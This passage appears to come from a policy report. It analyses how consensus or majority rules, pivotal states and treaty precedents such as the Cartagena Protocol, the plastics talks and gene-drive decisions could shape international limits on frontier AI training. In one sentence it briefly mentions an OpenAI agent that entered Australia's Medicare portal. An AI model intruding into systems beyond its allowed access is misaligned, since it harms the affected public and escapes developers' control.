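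India and the EU had Mythos, lost it in the June suspension and regained it in July, while many other governments never had it. If fear of losing access keeps governments from criticising American controls, those that regained access should have criticised the controls less since July than similar governments that never had it.

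## Working out how the decision rule turns preferences into a text

After judging what each government wants and how far pressure from suppliers might move it, an estimator still has to work out what text those governments would agree on, which depends on the decision rule. Most treaty talks use consensus, under which participants adopt a text only if none of them objects. Governments that produce a weak limit by consensus might produce a much stricter one by majority vote.

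### The least willing government

In 1980 Arild Underdal, a political scientist who studied fisheries management, proposed the "law of the least ambitious program". If every significant party must agree to a measure, and they judge it only on its merits, it will go no further than what is "acceptable to the least enthusiastic party". Hovi and Sprinz explain in *The Limits of the Law of the Least Ambitious Program* that the law assumes that decisions need unanimity, that governments choose according to the consequences they expect, and that each cares only about its own gains. Underdal accepted that arguments, payments or pressure can sometimes move a reluctant government.

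Suppose negotiators are setting a limit on a strictness scale from 0 (no limit) to 10. Two developer states prefer 2 and 5. Five non-developer states then join the talks, followed by one more that wants hardly any limit.

| Participants | Preferred strictness | Text by consensus | Text by majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two developer states | 2, 5 | 2 | 2, since a majority of two is both |
| Five non-developer states join | 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 | 2 | 5 |
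| One more joins | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 | 1 | Between 4 and 5 |

With seven states, 5 wins the vote because four of them want at least 5 and four want at most 5, so neither a weaker text nor a stricter one can beat it. Under consensus, the five newcomers don't change the text, although three of them want a stricter limit than either developer state does. The eighth state lowers it, which is the only way a newcomer can change the text under consensus. People who expect wider participation to loosen thresholds are therefore often assuming that the talks will need consensus and that some newcomer will be less willing than everyone already there.

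Predicting a consensus text of exactly 2 is cautious, because a government may accept a stricter text than it prefers. If the alternative is no limit at all, and each state dislikes a text that is too strict as much as one that is equally too weak, the state at 2 should accept any text up to just below 4, and the state at 1 should accept any text up to just below 2.

Hovi and Sprinz show that even the order of voting can matter. Suppose negotiators must choose between texts at 2 and 3. Each text needs everyone's consent, and there is no limit if both fail. If they vote first on 3, the stricter text, the state at 2 can block it, knowing that everyone will then accept 2. If they vote first on 2, the stricter states can block it, and the state at 2 must then choose between 3 and no limit. The chair who sets the order could therefore tighten the text, provided everyone believes the rejected version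 won't be voted on again.

### Whose refusal matters

In 1998 Underdal narrowed his law to "pivotal" parties, meaning those the others can't do without. The state at 1 in the example hosts no frontier developer, so it isn't pivotal for Limit A. The others could adopt the limit without that state and still cover every frontier model. They would fall to 1 only if they insisted on that state's signature, as a summit host might.

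Limit B has different pivotal states, such as Malaysia, whose large data centres have to be policed. An analyst who uses one list of indispensable states for both limits will overestimate how much a country like Malaysia could weaken limit A by refusing.

The developer state at 2 is pivotal for A. Suppose it hosts 60% of frontier development and stays out of the majority text. That text has a strictness of 5 but covers only 40% of development, so it scores 5 × 40% = 2. The consensus text has a strictness of 2 and covers all development, so it also scores 2, and the vote has gained nothing. If the state hosted only 30%, the majority text would score 5 × 70% = 3.5 and clearly be better.

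This multiplication assumes that the holdout does nothing on its own to reduce risk and that risk is proportional to a country's share of development. The majority text would be worth less than 2 if researchers and investment moved to the holdout to escape the limit, and more if the holdout kept reasonable rules of its own.

The real shares are less favourable than those in the example. If the UN panel's figures for computing power are a fair guide, the United States has about 75% of frontier development and China about 15%. A text without the United States would cover at most 25%, so it would need a strictness of 8 to match a text with a strictness of 2 that covered everyone. A text with neither country would cover about 10% and score only 1 at the maximum strictness of 10.

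### Small and strict, or broad and shallow

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom argued in 1998 that an agreement should start with the most committed states. Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, explains their reasoning with eleven states ordered from most to least willing. If all eleven vote on one common policy, they adopt the one the sixth state prefers. If the five most willing found the agreement alone, they adopt the one the third state prefers, which is much stricter. Others can join later, as they become ready to accept that level.

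This advice is sensible for pollution because the committed states pollute too, but with frontier AI the committed states may have nothing to restrain. Norway, Finland and Kenya could found a very strict club for Limit A without delaying any training runs. The advice works only if the founders include at least one government that hosts a frontier developer.

The economist Scott Barrett focuses more on what keeps a treaty together. No authority can force a state to sign, and a state that has signed can usually withdraw. A treaty therefore has to be self-enforcing: each member must be better off inside than outside, and any penalty must be one that the others would really impose. In *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, Barrett points out that punishing a country usually hurts the countries that punish it. Cooperation is therefore often hardest when it would do the most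 good, because the more a government can gain by leaving the effort to others, the larger the penalty needed to deter it and the less credible that penalty is.

Even when every country joins a consensus treaty, they can all free ride by agreeing to do too little, since a stricter text would need penalties that nobody believes would be imposed. The two models in Barrett (1994), *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, imply that such treaties achieve little when many countries share a resource.

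Treaty members would struggle to make a penalty for staying out of Limit A believable. They could refuse to buy AI from a country outside the treaty, much as the Montreal Protocol restricted trade in ozone-depleting chemicals with non-members. But to punish the United States this way, Norway would have to cut its own hospitals and companies off from American models. The same threat against a small developer state would be much easier to carry out.

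Barrett also argues, in *Consensus Treaties* (2002), that countries can sometimes do better with a "broad but shallow" treaty than with a "narrow but deep" one. In the earlier article, he finds the broad treaty especially attractive when the total cost of acting falls as more countries take part. This probably applies to Limit A, because a company loses less from a pause if its rivals pause too. But only the participation of other developer states lowers the cost. Malawi's signature may make the treaty more legitimate, but it doesn't reduce OpenAI's losses from a pause.

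### When members accept different obligations

Gilligan replies that the trade-off between broad and deep agreements results from a single assumption, that every member must set its policy at the same level. In his model, a government proposes a list of states to invite and a separate level for each, and the agreement takes effect only if all of them accept. A reluctant state can then join at a weak level without lowering anyone else's. Real treaties often work this way. For example, the Kyoto Protocol set different greenhouse gas targets for different countries.

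In the worked example, the developer state with 60% of development could accept a strictness of 2 while the other accepts 5. The average strictness, weighted by share of development, is then 2 × 60% + 5 × 40%, or 3.2, which is higher than under either the consensus text or the majority text with a holdout.

But in Gilligan's model, a state's ideal policy doesn't depend on what its rivals do. AI companies compete, and a government that would accept 5 if everyone did may refuse if its main rival only has to accept 2. If it also falls back to 2, the 3.2 becomes 2 again. The catastrophe may also come from a country with the weaker obligation, because an exemption doesn't make a dangerous model any safer.

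Giving states different obligations is therefore most useful where it doesn't affect the trigger. Developer states could accept outside testing and pauses, while non-developer states promise only to report incidents and to adopt the same rules if they host a frontier developer. India would probably resist that last promise. Exempting future developers to overcome this resistance would make the text easier to sign, but would loosen it once new states hosted frontier developers.

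### What happened with 211 environmental treaties

Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues, in *Is there a “Depth versus Participation” dilemma in international cooperation?*, tested whether demanding treaties attract fewer members. They read 211 global environmental treaties and protocols, recorded whether each had certain features, and counted how many countries had ratified it by 2006. They controlled for each treaty's subject and how long it had been open.

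| Feature of the treaty | Difference in ratifications |
|---|---|
| Specific numerical targets | 30% fewer |
| Monitoring | No significant effect |
| Enforcement | No significant effect |
| A way to settle disputes | 29% more |
| Assistance for all members | 79% more |
| Assistance for developing countries | 648% more |

Only the first row fits the idea that strictness drives countries away. Countries avoided precise targets but not monitoring or enforcement, and treaties that offered help attracted many more members. If the same pattern applied to AI, adding a measurable trigger would reduce a text's ratifications from 100 to about 70. If the 30 missing states hosted no frontier developer, Limit A would lose no coverage.

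These results support strict treaties less than they appear to. Bernauer and colleagues could study only completed agreements, so a strict proposal that collapsed isn't in the data, and one that negotiators weakened until everyone could accept it appears as a mild treaty. They acknowledge that this probably makes precise obligations look less off-putting than they are. The monitoring and enforcement provisions may also be too weak to deter governments from joining. The 648% figure surely doesn't reflect the effect of money alone, because negotiators tend to include aid when they want poor countries to join.

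The Mediterranean Plan's members reached consensus by removing any meaningful restriction on dumping, and pollution then increased, according to Downs and his colleagues (quoted by Bernauer and colleagues). Judged only by how many countries signed, the plan would have looked successful.

The stage of the negotiation may also matter. Chacha and Nussipov, in *The breadth-depth trade-off and varieties of preferential trade agreements*, argue that large groups make shallower first agreements because their members want such different things, but that this should not be true of follow-up agreements. There is no general agreement on AI thresholds yet, so it is safer to expect a larger group to reach a shallower one.

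### Consensus also protects a limit that already exists

Before there is a treaty, each government does as it likes if the talks fail, so the least willing one has the advantage. Once a limit is in force, a failed vote may leave it in place. Hovi and Sprinz give the example of the 1990 sanctions on Iraq. Any permanent member of the UN Security Council could have vetoed the sanctions, but once they were imposed, any permanent member could veto lifting them.

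Suppose governments adopted Limit A at a strictness of 5 and could change it only by consensus. A member that later wanted 2 would need the agreement of the state that wanted 8. It could still withdraw, but it couldn't weaken the rule for everyone else. Admitting more states before adoption can loosen the text, but admitting them afterwards makes it harder to loosen because each new member must also agree to any change.

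The same protection would make it harder to tighten an outdated threshold. A fixed cap on training compute, for instance, loosens as algorithms improve, and under consensus one government could block a lower cap. Negotiators could adopt the treaty by consensus and let a technical committee update the threshold by majority vote. Estimators should still check whether such a committee would vote in practice. Hovi and Sprinz reproduce figures for environmental agreements in which unanimity or consensus makes up 47% of the formal decision rules but 79% of those that members use. Qualified majorities, such as two-thirds, make up 22% of the formal rules and 8% of those used.

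### The talks on autonomous weapons

The more than 120 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons decide by consensus. They began discussing autonomous weapons in 2014 and endorsed eleven non-binding guiding principles in 2019. In 2021 many wanted to start negotiating a treaty, but Russia, India and the United States were among those opposed, so the parties agreed on more talks instead. A later mandate let them draft elements of an agreement without deciding whether it would be a treaty. The talks are now due to run until 2028.

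After twelve years, the result is close to what Underdal's law predicts. The governments that blocked a treaty were military powers with an interest in such weapons, while most states without that interest wanted stricter rules. The General Assembly got around these objections by majority vote, but produced only recommendations.

Governments that want a strict rule can also leave the consensus forum. In the 1990s, supporters of a ban on anti-personnel mines gave up on the same convention and negotiated a separate treaty, which they signed in 1997. More than 160 states joined, but the United States, Russia and China never did. Five members that border Russia withdrew in 2025 and early 2026, which illustrates Barrett's point that participation stays voluntary.

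Leaving to write a separate treaty would achieve less for Limit A than it did for the mine ban. Many of the countries that joined the mine ban had mines to destroy or could easily have bought some, so each new member reduced the danger a little. Most states that joined a separate treaty on Limit A would have no frontier training to stop.

### The plastics treaty

In 2022 governments decided to negotiate a binding treaty on plastic pollution by the end of 2024. The draft rules of procedure allowed a two-thirds vote as a last resort. At a session in Paris in 2023, Saudi Arabia and several other states objected to voting, and delegates spent about two days arguing about it without reaching agreement. A minority can therefore protect its veto before anyone discusses the substance, and an estimator should read the rules of procedure before the first draft of the treaty.

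At the talks in Busan in late 2024, more than 100 countries supported a proposal from Panama for a global target to cut plastic production. Oil-producing states wanted a treaty about waste instead, and the session ended without agreement. In August 2025 the chair of the talks in Geneva offered a compromise text with no limit on production. Many of the governments that wanted a limit rejected it, and the talks failed again. In February 2026 the negotiators met for one day to elect a new chair.

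The chair's draft was the least ambitious program, as the law predicts, but it was not adopted because the ambitious states also had a veto and refused it. Refusing may be reasonable, since a weak treaty can remove the pressure for a strong one. If a state values a text in proportion to its strictness score, it should refuse a 2 today when it thinks doing so gives it more than a 40% chance of a 5 later. Refusing is riskier for AI, because companies would keep training more capable models in the meantime.

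The plastics talks are also evidence that developing countries don't always dilute texts. Panama, Rwanda and many island states wanted strict limits on plastic production, while Saudi Arabia and other producers, which profit from it, resisted them. Material interests would lead one to expect that countries profiting from frontier AI would likewise resist limits on developing it.

### The least willing state may already be inside

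The United States opposed a global regulatory body for AI at the UN Security Council in September 2026. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, urged governments to build their own expertise and institutions instead. International cooperation would focus on sharing best practices, Hürriyet Daily News reported. Sharing best practices involves no trigger and requires nobody to stop anything, so the American position on an international Limit A is probably between 0 and 1 on the strictness scale.

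If the United States is at 1 and its consent is necessary, consensus produces a text at 1 however many other governments take part. Kenya, Norway and Malawi can neither raise nor lower it. Only a newcomer less willing than the United States could lower it, and the most obvious candidate is Argentina, whose president opposes regulating AI in advance. The others could leave Argentina out, though, because its consent isn't necessary.

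This could change quickly. The United States signed the Bletchley and Seoul texts under its previous president. If a later American government wanted a strictness of 5, a reluctant newcomer could make a consensus text much weaker. Wider participation is therefore least likely to loosen a consensus limit when the main developer state already opposes limits, and the risk grows as that state becomes more willing to accept them.

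Isolation might move the United States, but the precedents aren't encouraging. Hovi and Sprinz recount a 1980s dispute over pollution from power stations, in which other European governments compensated Britain's allies and Britain eventually gave way once it was alone. But Britain had much more to lose from annoying its partners than the United States does. The United States was almost alone in the vote on the UN's scientific panel, and its position didn't soften. Britain plans to put AI at the centre of its G20 presidency in 2027, but the G20 also works by consensus, and the United States is a member.

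The example estimator's 52% chance that wider participation weakens language on catastrophe should now be split into two estimates, one for consensus and one for voting. If she expects consensus 79% of the time, as in the environmental agreements, and puts the chance of weaker language at 30% when governments vote, her estimate under consensus has to be about 58% to keep the average at 52%. That seems too high when the United States already keeps the text weak. If she lowers it to 50%, her overall estimate falls to 46%.

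### Signs of dilution in a draft

The easiest way to find dilution is to compare two drafts of the same clause, one part of stringency at a time. The drafts of Limit A below are invented examples.

| Part of stringency | Earlier draft | Diluted draft |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger level | A model that breaks into a defended network in an agreed test | A model that poses significant risk, in its developer's judgement |
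| Scope | Further training and internal use | Models offered to the public, except for national security |
| Required response | The developer must stop until outsiders clear its safeguards | The developer should take appropriate measures |
| Binding force | Governments must penalise violations | Governments act according to national circumstances |
| Share of developers covered | Every developer in a member state | Developers that choose to take part |

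Some changes are harder to spot because the strict wording stays in the text. Negotiators may move the trigger to an annex to be finished later, or give every member a veto over updating it. They may also have the treaty take effect only after a certain number of states ratify it, which sounds demanding but could bring it into force without any developer state. A better condition would be ratification by states that host, say, 80% of frontier development, although this would give the largest of them a veto.

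Square brackets in a draft mark wording that governments haven't agreed on. When a strict clause in brackets is later dropped, a proposal has failed, but governments haven't loosened a limit they had agreed on. Analysts who compare only the most ambitious draft with the final text therefore tend to overstate how much negotiations weakened the limits.

A milder tone is not reliable evidence of a weaker text either. Negotiators could delete the word "catastrophic" and add a mandatory test, and the text would be stricter. The surest check is to take a real model, such as Astra, and compare what each draft would have required its developer to do. If the earlier draft would have required the developer to stop training and the later one only to file a report, the negotiators have weakened the limit.

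## Testing the estimate against biosafety and synthetic biology

No negotiation open to every country has yet produced a capability threshold for AI, so the estimate has to be tested on another technology. Genetic engineering is probably the best candidate. In the 1990s the United States and a few other farm exporters grew most of the world's genetically modified crops, and most developing countries wanted stricter rules on them. The talks worked by consensus, which gave developing countries real influence, and there are now more than 25 years of results to examine.

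### Negotiating the Cartagena Protocol

The Convention on Biological Diversity, the main UN treaty on nature, requires its members to consider rules for the safe transfer of "living modified organisms", such as genetically engineered seeds. In 1995 the members agreed to negotiate a protocol focused on movement across borders, so from the start the talks largely excluded laboratory research in the exporting countries.

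Negotiators arrived in Cartagena, Colombia, in February 1999 hoping to finish, but they had not resolved any of the basic issues, according to *The Biosafety Protocol* (2000), a law article. Six exporters had formed the Miami Group the previous summer: Argentina, Australia, Canada, Chile, the United States and Uruguay. The United States could not formally block a consensus because it had never ratified the convention, but its five partners could.

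Most developing countries belonged to the Like-Minded Group, led by Ethiopia. *Sprouting up*, an account by GRAIN, which campaigns for small farmers, puts the group's membership at 130. Multinational Monitor (1999) counts only about 125 countries outside the Miami Group, including the European countries that often supported the developing ones.

A country's stake in exports predicted its side better than its income did. Argentina, Chile and Uruguay were developing countries but sided with the United States. Norway joined Japan, Mexico, South Korea and Switzerland in a Compromise Group, according to the *Summary report, 12–19 March 2008* from Earth Negotiations Bulletin, which covers UN environmental talks.

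| Issue | Miami Group | Like-Minded Group | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grain for food, feed or processing | Leave it out | Include it | Included, under a lighter procedure than seeds |
| Precaution | No separate ground for refusing imports | A ground for refusing imports | A ground for refusing imports |
| Trade agreements | Trade rules unaffected | The protocol at least equal to them | The preamble leaves existing trade duties unchanged but denies that the protocol is subordinate |
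| Liability for damage | Leave it out | Include it | Postponed; a separate protocol followed in 2010 |

The first row mattered most commercially. GRAIN estimated that leaving out grain would exempt 90% of the trade. It also complained that the Like-Minded Group had already accepted a much weaker draft in Cartagena. The Miami Group rejected even that draft, and the talks collapsed. After three more sets of informal consultations, governments adopted the protocol in Montreal on 29 January 2000.

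### Consent and precaution in the final text

The protocol's main tool is "advance informed agreement". Before first shipping a modified organism meant for release into the environment, such as seed for planting, the exporter must notify the importing country and supply information about the risks. The importing country has 90 days to acknowledge the notice and 270 days to decide. Its silence does not count as consent, and the country can make the exporter pay for a risk assessment.

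Article 10 of the Cartagena Protocol applies precaution when a country decides on an import. A lack of scientific certainty about possible harm "shall not prevent that Party from taking a decision" to avoid or minimise it (Centre for International Law, *2000 Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety to the Convention on Biological Diversity*, 2000). An importing country can therefore refuse a seed without first proving that it is dangerous.

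Grain for eating or processing doesn't need this prior consent. A government that approves such a crop at home must post the decision on a shared website, and other governments can then apply their own import laws. Shipments must carry a notice that they "may contain" modified organisms. The consent procedure also exempts organisms for "contained use", which includes most laboratory work.

The protocol took effect in 2003 and now has more than 170 members. The United States, the main developer of the technology, never joined, and of the six countries in the Miami Group only Uruguay later ratified it. American companies still had to follow importing countries' laws to sell there.

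### African rules and Zambia's refusal

Some African governments went further than the protocol. In 2001 the Organisation of African Unity endorsed a model law that its members could copy. It required approval for imports, sales and releases of modified organisms, and even for contained use, so it would have restricted laboratory work as well as trade. It also covered products made from these organisms and imposed strict liability, under which a company must pay for harm even if it was not careless. But the law applied only in countries that adopted it, and few of those countries had laboratories developing modified crops.

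In 2002 a drought left more than two million Zambians in need of food aid, and the United States offered maize that included genetically modified varieties. President Levy Mwanawasa called it "poison" and refused it, even after a team of Zambian scientists had toured laboratories abroad to study the evidence. His government doubted that the maize was safe to eat, and feared that farmers would plant some of it and European buyers would then reject Zambian exports. Malawi, Mozambique and Zimbabwe also worried about planting but accepted the maize on the condition that it was milled first.

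Zambia refused the maize a year before the protocol took effect, under its existing right to control its own border. The case is therefore evidence of what the Zambian government wanted but not of what the protocol achieved. Malawi's condition that the maize be milled is a better model for drafting a limit, because milling removed the specific danger and still let people eat.

### Gene drives and synthetic biology

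A parent normally passes a given copy of a gene to about half of its offspring. A gene drive raises that share to nearly all, so an engineered change can spread through a wild population and across borders. A gene drive could reduce the number of mosquitoes that carry malaria, or have irreversible effects on ecosystems.

Members of the biodiversity convention rejected a moratorium on gene drives in 2016. In 2018 they adopted decision 14/19, which calls on governments to release gene-drive organisms only if a sound risk assessment has been done for the particular case, measures to manage the risk are in place, and, where appropriate, the indigenous peoples and local communities who might be affected have been asked for their consent. These conditions also apply to experimental releases.

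These conditions make the decision a threshold rather than a red line. It is fairly strict about what it covers and the response it requires, but it is not binding because the members only "called upon" governments to comply.

Later decisions moved towards sharing the technology. *Biodiversity meeting agrees on limited action on technology and synthetic biology* (Lim, 2022) reported that governments agreed in 2022 to scan for new developments in synthetic biology (the design or redesign of living things), but only for one period between conferences. At the next conference, in 2024, they argued over whether to continue the scanning, according to Third World Network, a group critical of the technology. Decision 16/21 set up a new expert group and started work on an action plan for training and technology transfer. The same conference welcomed guidance on assessing the risks of gene drives.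 The Outreach Network for Gene Drive Research, which supports the research, describes this guidance as voluntary.

Negotiators met again in Nairobi in the summer of 2026. Down To Earth's *Amid concurrence and disagreement over various issues, SBSTTA28 ends in Nairobi* (2026) reports that many developing countries wanted money, training and access to technology, both to share in the benefits and to manage the risks. Their ministers made a similar request on AI at the UN. The draft that the negotiators sent on, the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Synthetic biology* (2026), still had brackets around "Adopts", "Takes note of" and "voluntary". Down To Earth's *Yerevan Pathway* reports that the full conference in Armenia adopted a decision on synthetic biology in October. Scoring that decision as tighter or looser would first require checking those three phrases in the final text.

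### The IUCN votes of October 2025

The members of the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN) include governments, non-governmental organisations and Indigenous peoples' organisations. They voted on two motions about genetic engineering in nature at the IUCN's congress in Abu Dhabi.

One version of Motion 133, IUCN's *Moratorium on genetically engineering wild species in natural ecosystems* (2025), called on members to consider releasing only products that do not involve "genetically modified wild organisms capable of replication and transmission in natural ecosystems", including gene drives. This wording sets a red line on release. Members approved several amendments and then rejected the motion. It lost by a single vote, according to *IUCN votes on gene editing in conservation* (2025) from GMWatch, a site that campaigns against genetic engineering.

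Motion 87 set a policy of judging each use of synthetic biology case by case. It passed with 88% in favour, according to *Innovation wins* (2025) by Revive & Restore, an organisation that promotes biotechnology in conservation. IUCN says the policy also covers uses in industry, agriculture and medicine that could affect nature.

These counts can't show whether developing countries wanted stricter rules. IUCN counts governments separately from other organisations, and a motion needs a majority in both groups, so a single vote in either group could have defeated Motion 133 even if most voting members supported it. If 88% supported the policy and about half supported the moratorium, at least about 38% supported both, assuming that roughly the same members voted each time. Dividing the voters into supporters and opponents of biotechnology would therefore misclassify more than a third of them.

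### Malaria divides African governments

Modified maize mainly helped farmers and seed companies outside Africa, but a gene drive against malaria would mainly help Africans. Malaria kills about 600,000 people a year, around 95% of them in Africa. If a gene drive has a 10% chance of preventing a fifth of the African deaths, each year of delay would lead to 11,400 more deaths on average. In the earlier model, a larger benefit like this raises a state's preferred ceiling.

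African positions changed in the direction the model predicts. An African Union panel had recommended investment in gene drives for malaria control, and in 2018 African negotiators opposed a moratorium that many African civil society groups wanted. Local benefit also made a difference in Tanzania, where the government stopped field trials of modified crops in 2018, but scientists working in a contained laboratory have since engineered mosquitoes that could form part of a gene drive.

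Burkina Faso went furthest with field work and then stopped it. In 2019 Target Malaria, a research project funded largely by the Gates Foundation, released several thousand sterile modified male mosquitoes without a gene drive in the village of Bana to build experience for later stages. In August 2025, with Burkinabè regulators' approval, the project released a second type, also without a gene drive. Within two weeks the military government had suspended the work and then ended the whole project. It also ordered the samples destroyed.

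The mosquitoes had passed the country's own risk assessment, and opponents objected to foreign funding and control as well as to the danger, so this case should not be coded simply as support for stricter safety rules. The test for export controls applies here too. If the government would have allowed the same mosquitoes from a programme run and funded within Burkina Faso, its objection was about who controlled the technology.

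Disagreement also continues in the formal talks. In *CBD SBSTTA-28*, O'Loughlin, who works at Target Malaria, describes the Nairobi debate from its perspective and stresses the opportunities. Third World Network replies that commercial and vested interests keep promoting unverified claims about benefits.

### Whether the precaution resembles Limit A or Limit B

Most biosafety rules restrict the spread of a technology, so they are closer to Limit B than to Limit A. But under B the supplier's government decides who may have the technology, while under the Cartagena Protocol the recipient's government does. Malawi could consistently support the protocol and oppose B, because both positions favor its control over what enters the country.

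| Rule | What it restrains | Who decides | Closest limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cartagena Protocol | First import of seeds and other organisms for release | Importing government | B, with the power reversed |
| African model law | Imports, releases and laboratory work at home | Home government | B for imports; A for domestic laboratories |
| 2018 gene-drive decision | Releases, including field experiments | Government where the release takes place | A, but after the laboratory stage |
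| IUCN Motion 133 (rejected) | Releases of self-spreading organisms | Nobody, since it had no exceptions | A red line on use |

An import rule would do little to restrain a frontier developer, whereas Limit A would stop the training itself. If a similar protocol covered AI models and Malawi received notice of Astra on its release date, 3 September 2026, Malawi's government would have until 31 May 2027 to decide whether Malawians could use it. OpenAI could keep training in the meantime, and by the deadline an open-weight model with similar cyber abilities might already be free to download.

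The 2018 decision matches A more closely because its conditions apply to experiments. But a laboratory in London could keep developing gene-drive mosquitoes in cages without meeting any of those conditions, whereas under A the developer would already need clearance to use the model internally.

### What differs between seeds and models

Inspectors can test imported grain in port, and millers can grind it so that it can't be planted. But a customs officer can't see a programmer in Lilongwe query a model in California or download its weights. Import controls on AI would therefore be much weaker than those on maize, so a government that wants protection has more reason to ask for limits on developers.

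Biosafety may also understate how much non-developer states should want Limit A, because the harm happens in different places. Modified maize can spread into neighbouring fields, but most of the damage would occur in or near countries that grow it, so a country could protect itself by refusing imports. Refusing a model would not have protected Australia from the agent that entered its Medicare portal, because that agent was working inside OpenAI. The Cartagena Protocol requires governments to notify countries that an accidental release might affect, which would be a useful clause to copy given Australia's twelve-week wait.

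Support for strict AI limits may also be weaker than the biosafety case suggests. Restrictions on modified crops could protect local farmers and seed sellers from competition, so some support for precaution was ordinary trade protection. Malawi has no comparable industry that would gain if OpenAI had to pause. India has companies that might gain, but only while their own models stay far below A's trigger.

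The developing countries also had a powerful ally in the European Union, which approved no new modified crops between 1998 and 2004. African exporters had reason to fear losing European customers if they planted such crops. No market of that size now refuses frontier AI. Developing countries would have some European support, since the leaders of Norway, Finland and several other EU states signed the appeal for mandatory testing, but companies in those countries keep buying American models.

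Gene drives resemble frontier AI more closely than maize does, because one country's release could affect its neighbours. Developing countries were also most divided over gene drives. Anyone who bases the estimate only on the Cartagena talks will therefore be too confident that wider participation tightens limits.

### Stricter on paper, and sometimes in practice

Wider participation made the import rules stricter on paper. Without the Like-Minded Group, the exporters would probably have agreed on a protocol that left out grain, if they had agreed on one at all. The final text was weaker than most countries wanted, as one would expect under consensus, but it was stricter than the position that the Miami Group, the least willing countries, took in Cartagena.

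In practice the effect was uneven. By 2019 only six African countries, including Malawi, grew modified crops, according to ISAAA, an organisation that promotes them. Some of the others had chosen caution, but many had no law under which anyone could approve a crop, so the protocol does not explain the whole difference. Precaution slowed the technology's spread into Africa but did not stop its development elsewhere. The area planted worldwide grew from about 44 million hectares in 2000 to 190 million in 2019.

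In one case, a broad group may have held back a technology before it reached any market. In 2000, members of the biodiversity convention recommended that governments not approve field tests of seeds engineered to produce sterile crops until there was enough scientific evidence. They reaffirmed this in 2006, and no company has sold such seeds. But Monsanto, the best-known company in the field, had already promised in 1999 not to commercialise them, so the recommendation may have changed little.

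The gene-drive decision tightened the rules on paper, but only as advice. Nobody is known to have released a gene-drive organism into the wild, but the technology has not been ready for long, which explains the lack of releases at least as well as the 2018 conditions do.

The example estimator should use this record to adjust her 50% estimate for consensus talks. She might judge that a success like the Cartagena Protocol was 55% likely if wider participation weakens language on catastrophe and 65% likely if it doesn't, which lowers the estimate to 46%. She might also judge that a split like the one over gene drives was 55% likely if wider participation weakens the language and 50% likely if it doesn't, which raises the estimate to 48%. With her other figures unchanged, her overall estimate falls from 46% to 44%. The change is small because import rules are only loosely related to Limit A.

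### What critics think the caution cost

Critics such as the political scientist Robert Paarlberg argue that African governments adopted the fears of rich Europeans, who could afford to go without modified crops. Their best-known example is Zambia, which refused modified maize offered as food aid. Relief agencies found other grain, and the mass deaths some had predicted did not follow, but replacing the maize took time when people were already hungry.

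Delay also does harm when nothing dramatic happens. The economist Justus Wesseler and colleagues estimated in 2017 that a one-year delay in approving an insect-resistant cowpea would cost Nigeria $33–46 million and lead to between 100 and 3,000 deaths. The thirtyfold range in deaths shows how much the estimate depends on assumptions about diet and health. Nigeria approved the crop in 2019.

Defenders of caution point out that promised benefits can disappoint. Burkina Faso began growing insect-resistant cotton commercially in 2008 and abandoned it within a decade, because the fibres were too short and sold for less. A government that waits can learn from such failures in other countries.

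With seeds, a country that chose to wait mostly bore the consequences itself, and its neighbours could choose differently, as Malawi did in 2002. Limit A would not let countries choose separately. If it delayed a model that could design a malaria drug, patients in Malawi would wait longer for the drug whether or not their government had voted for the limit.
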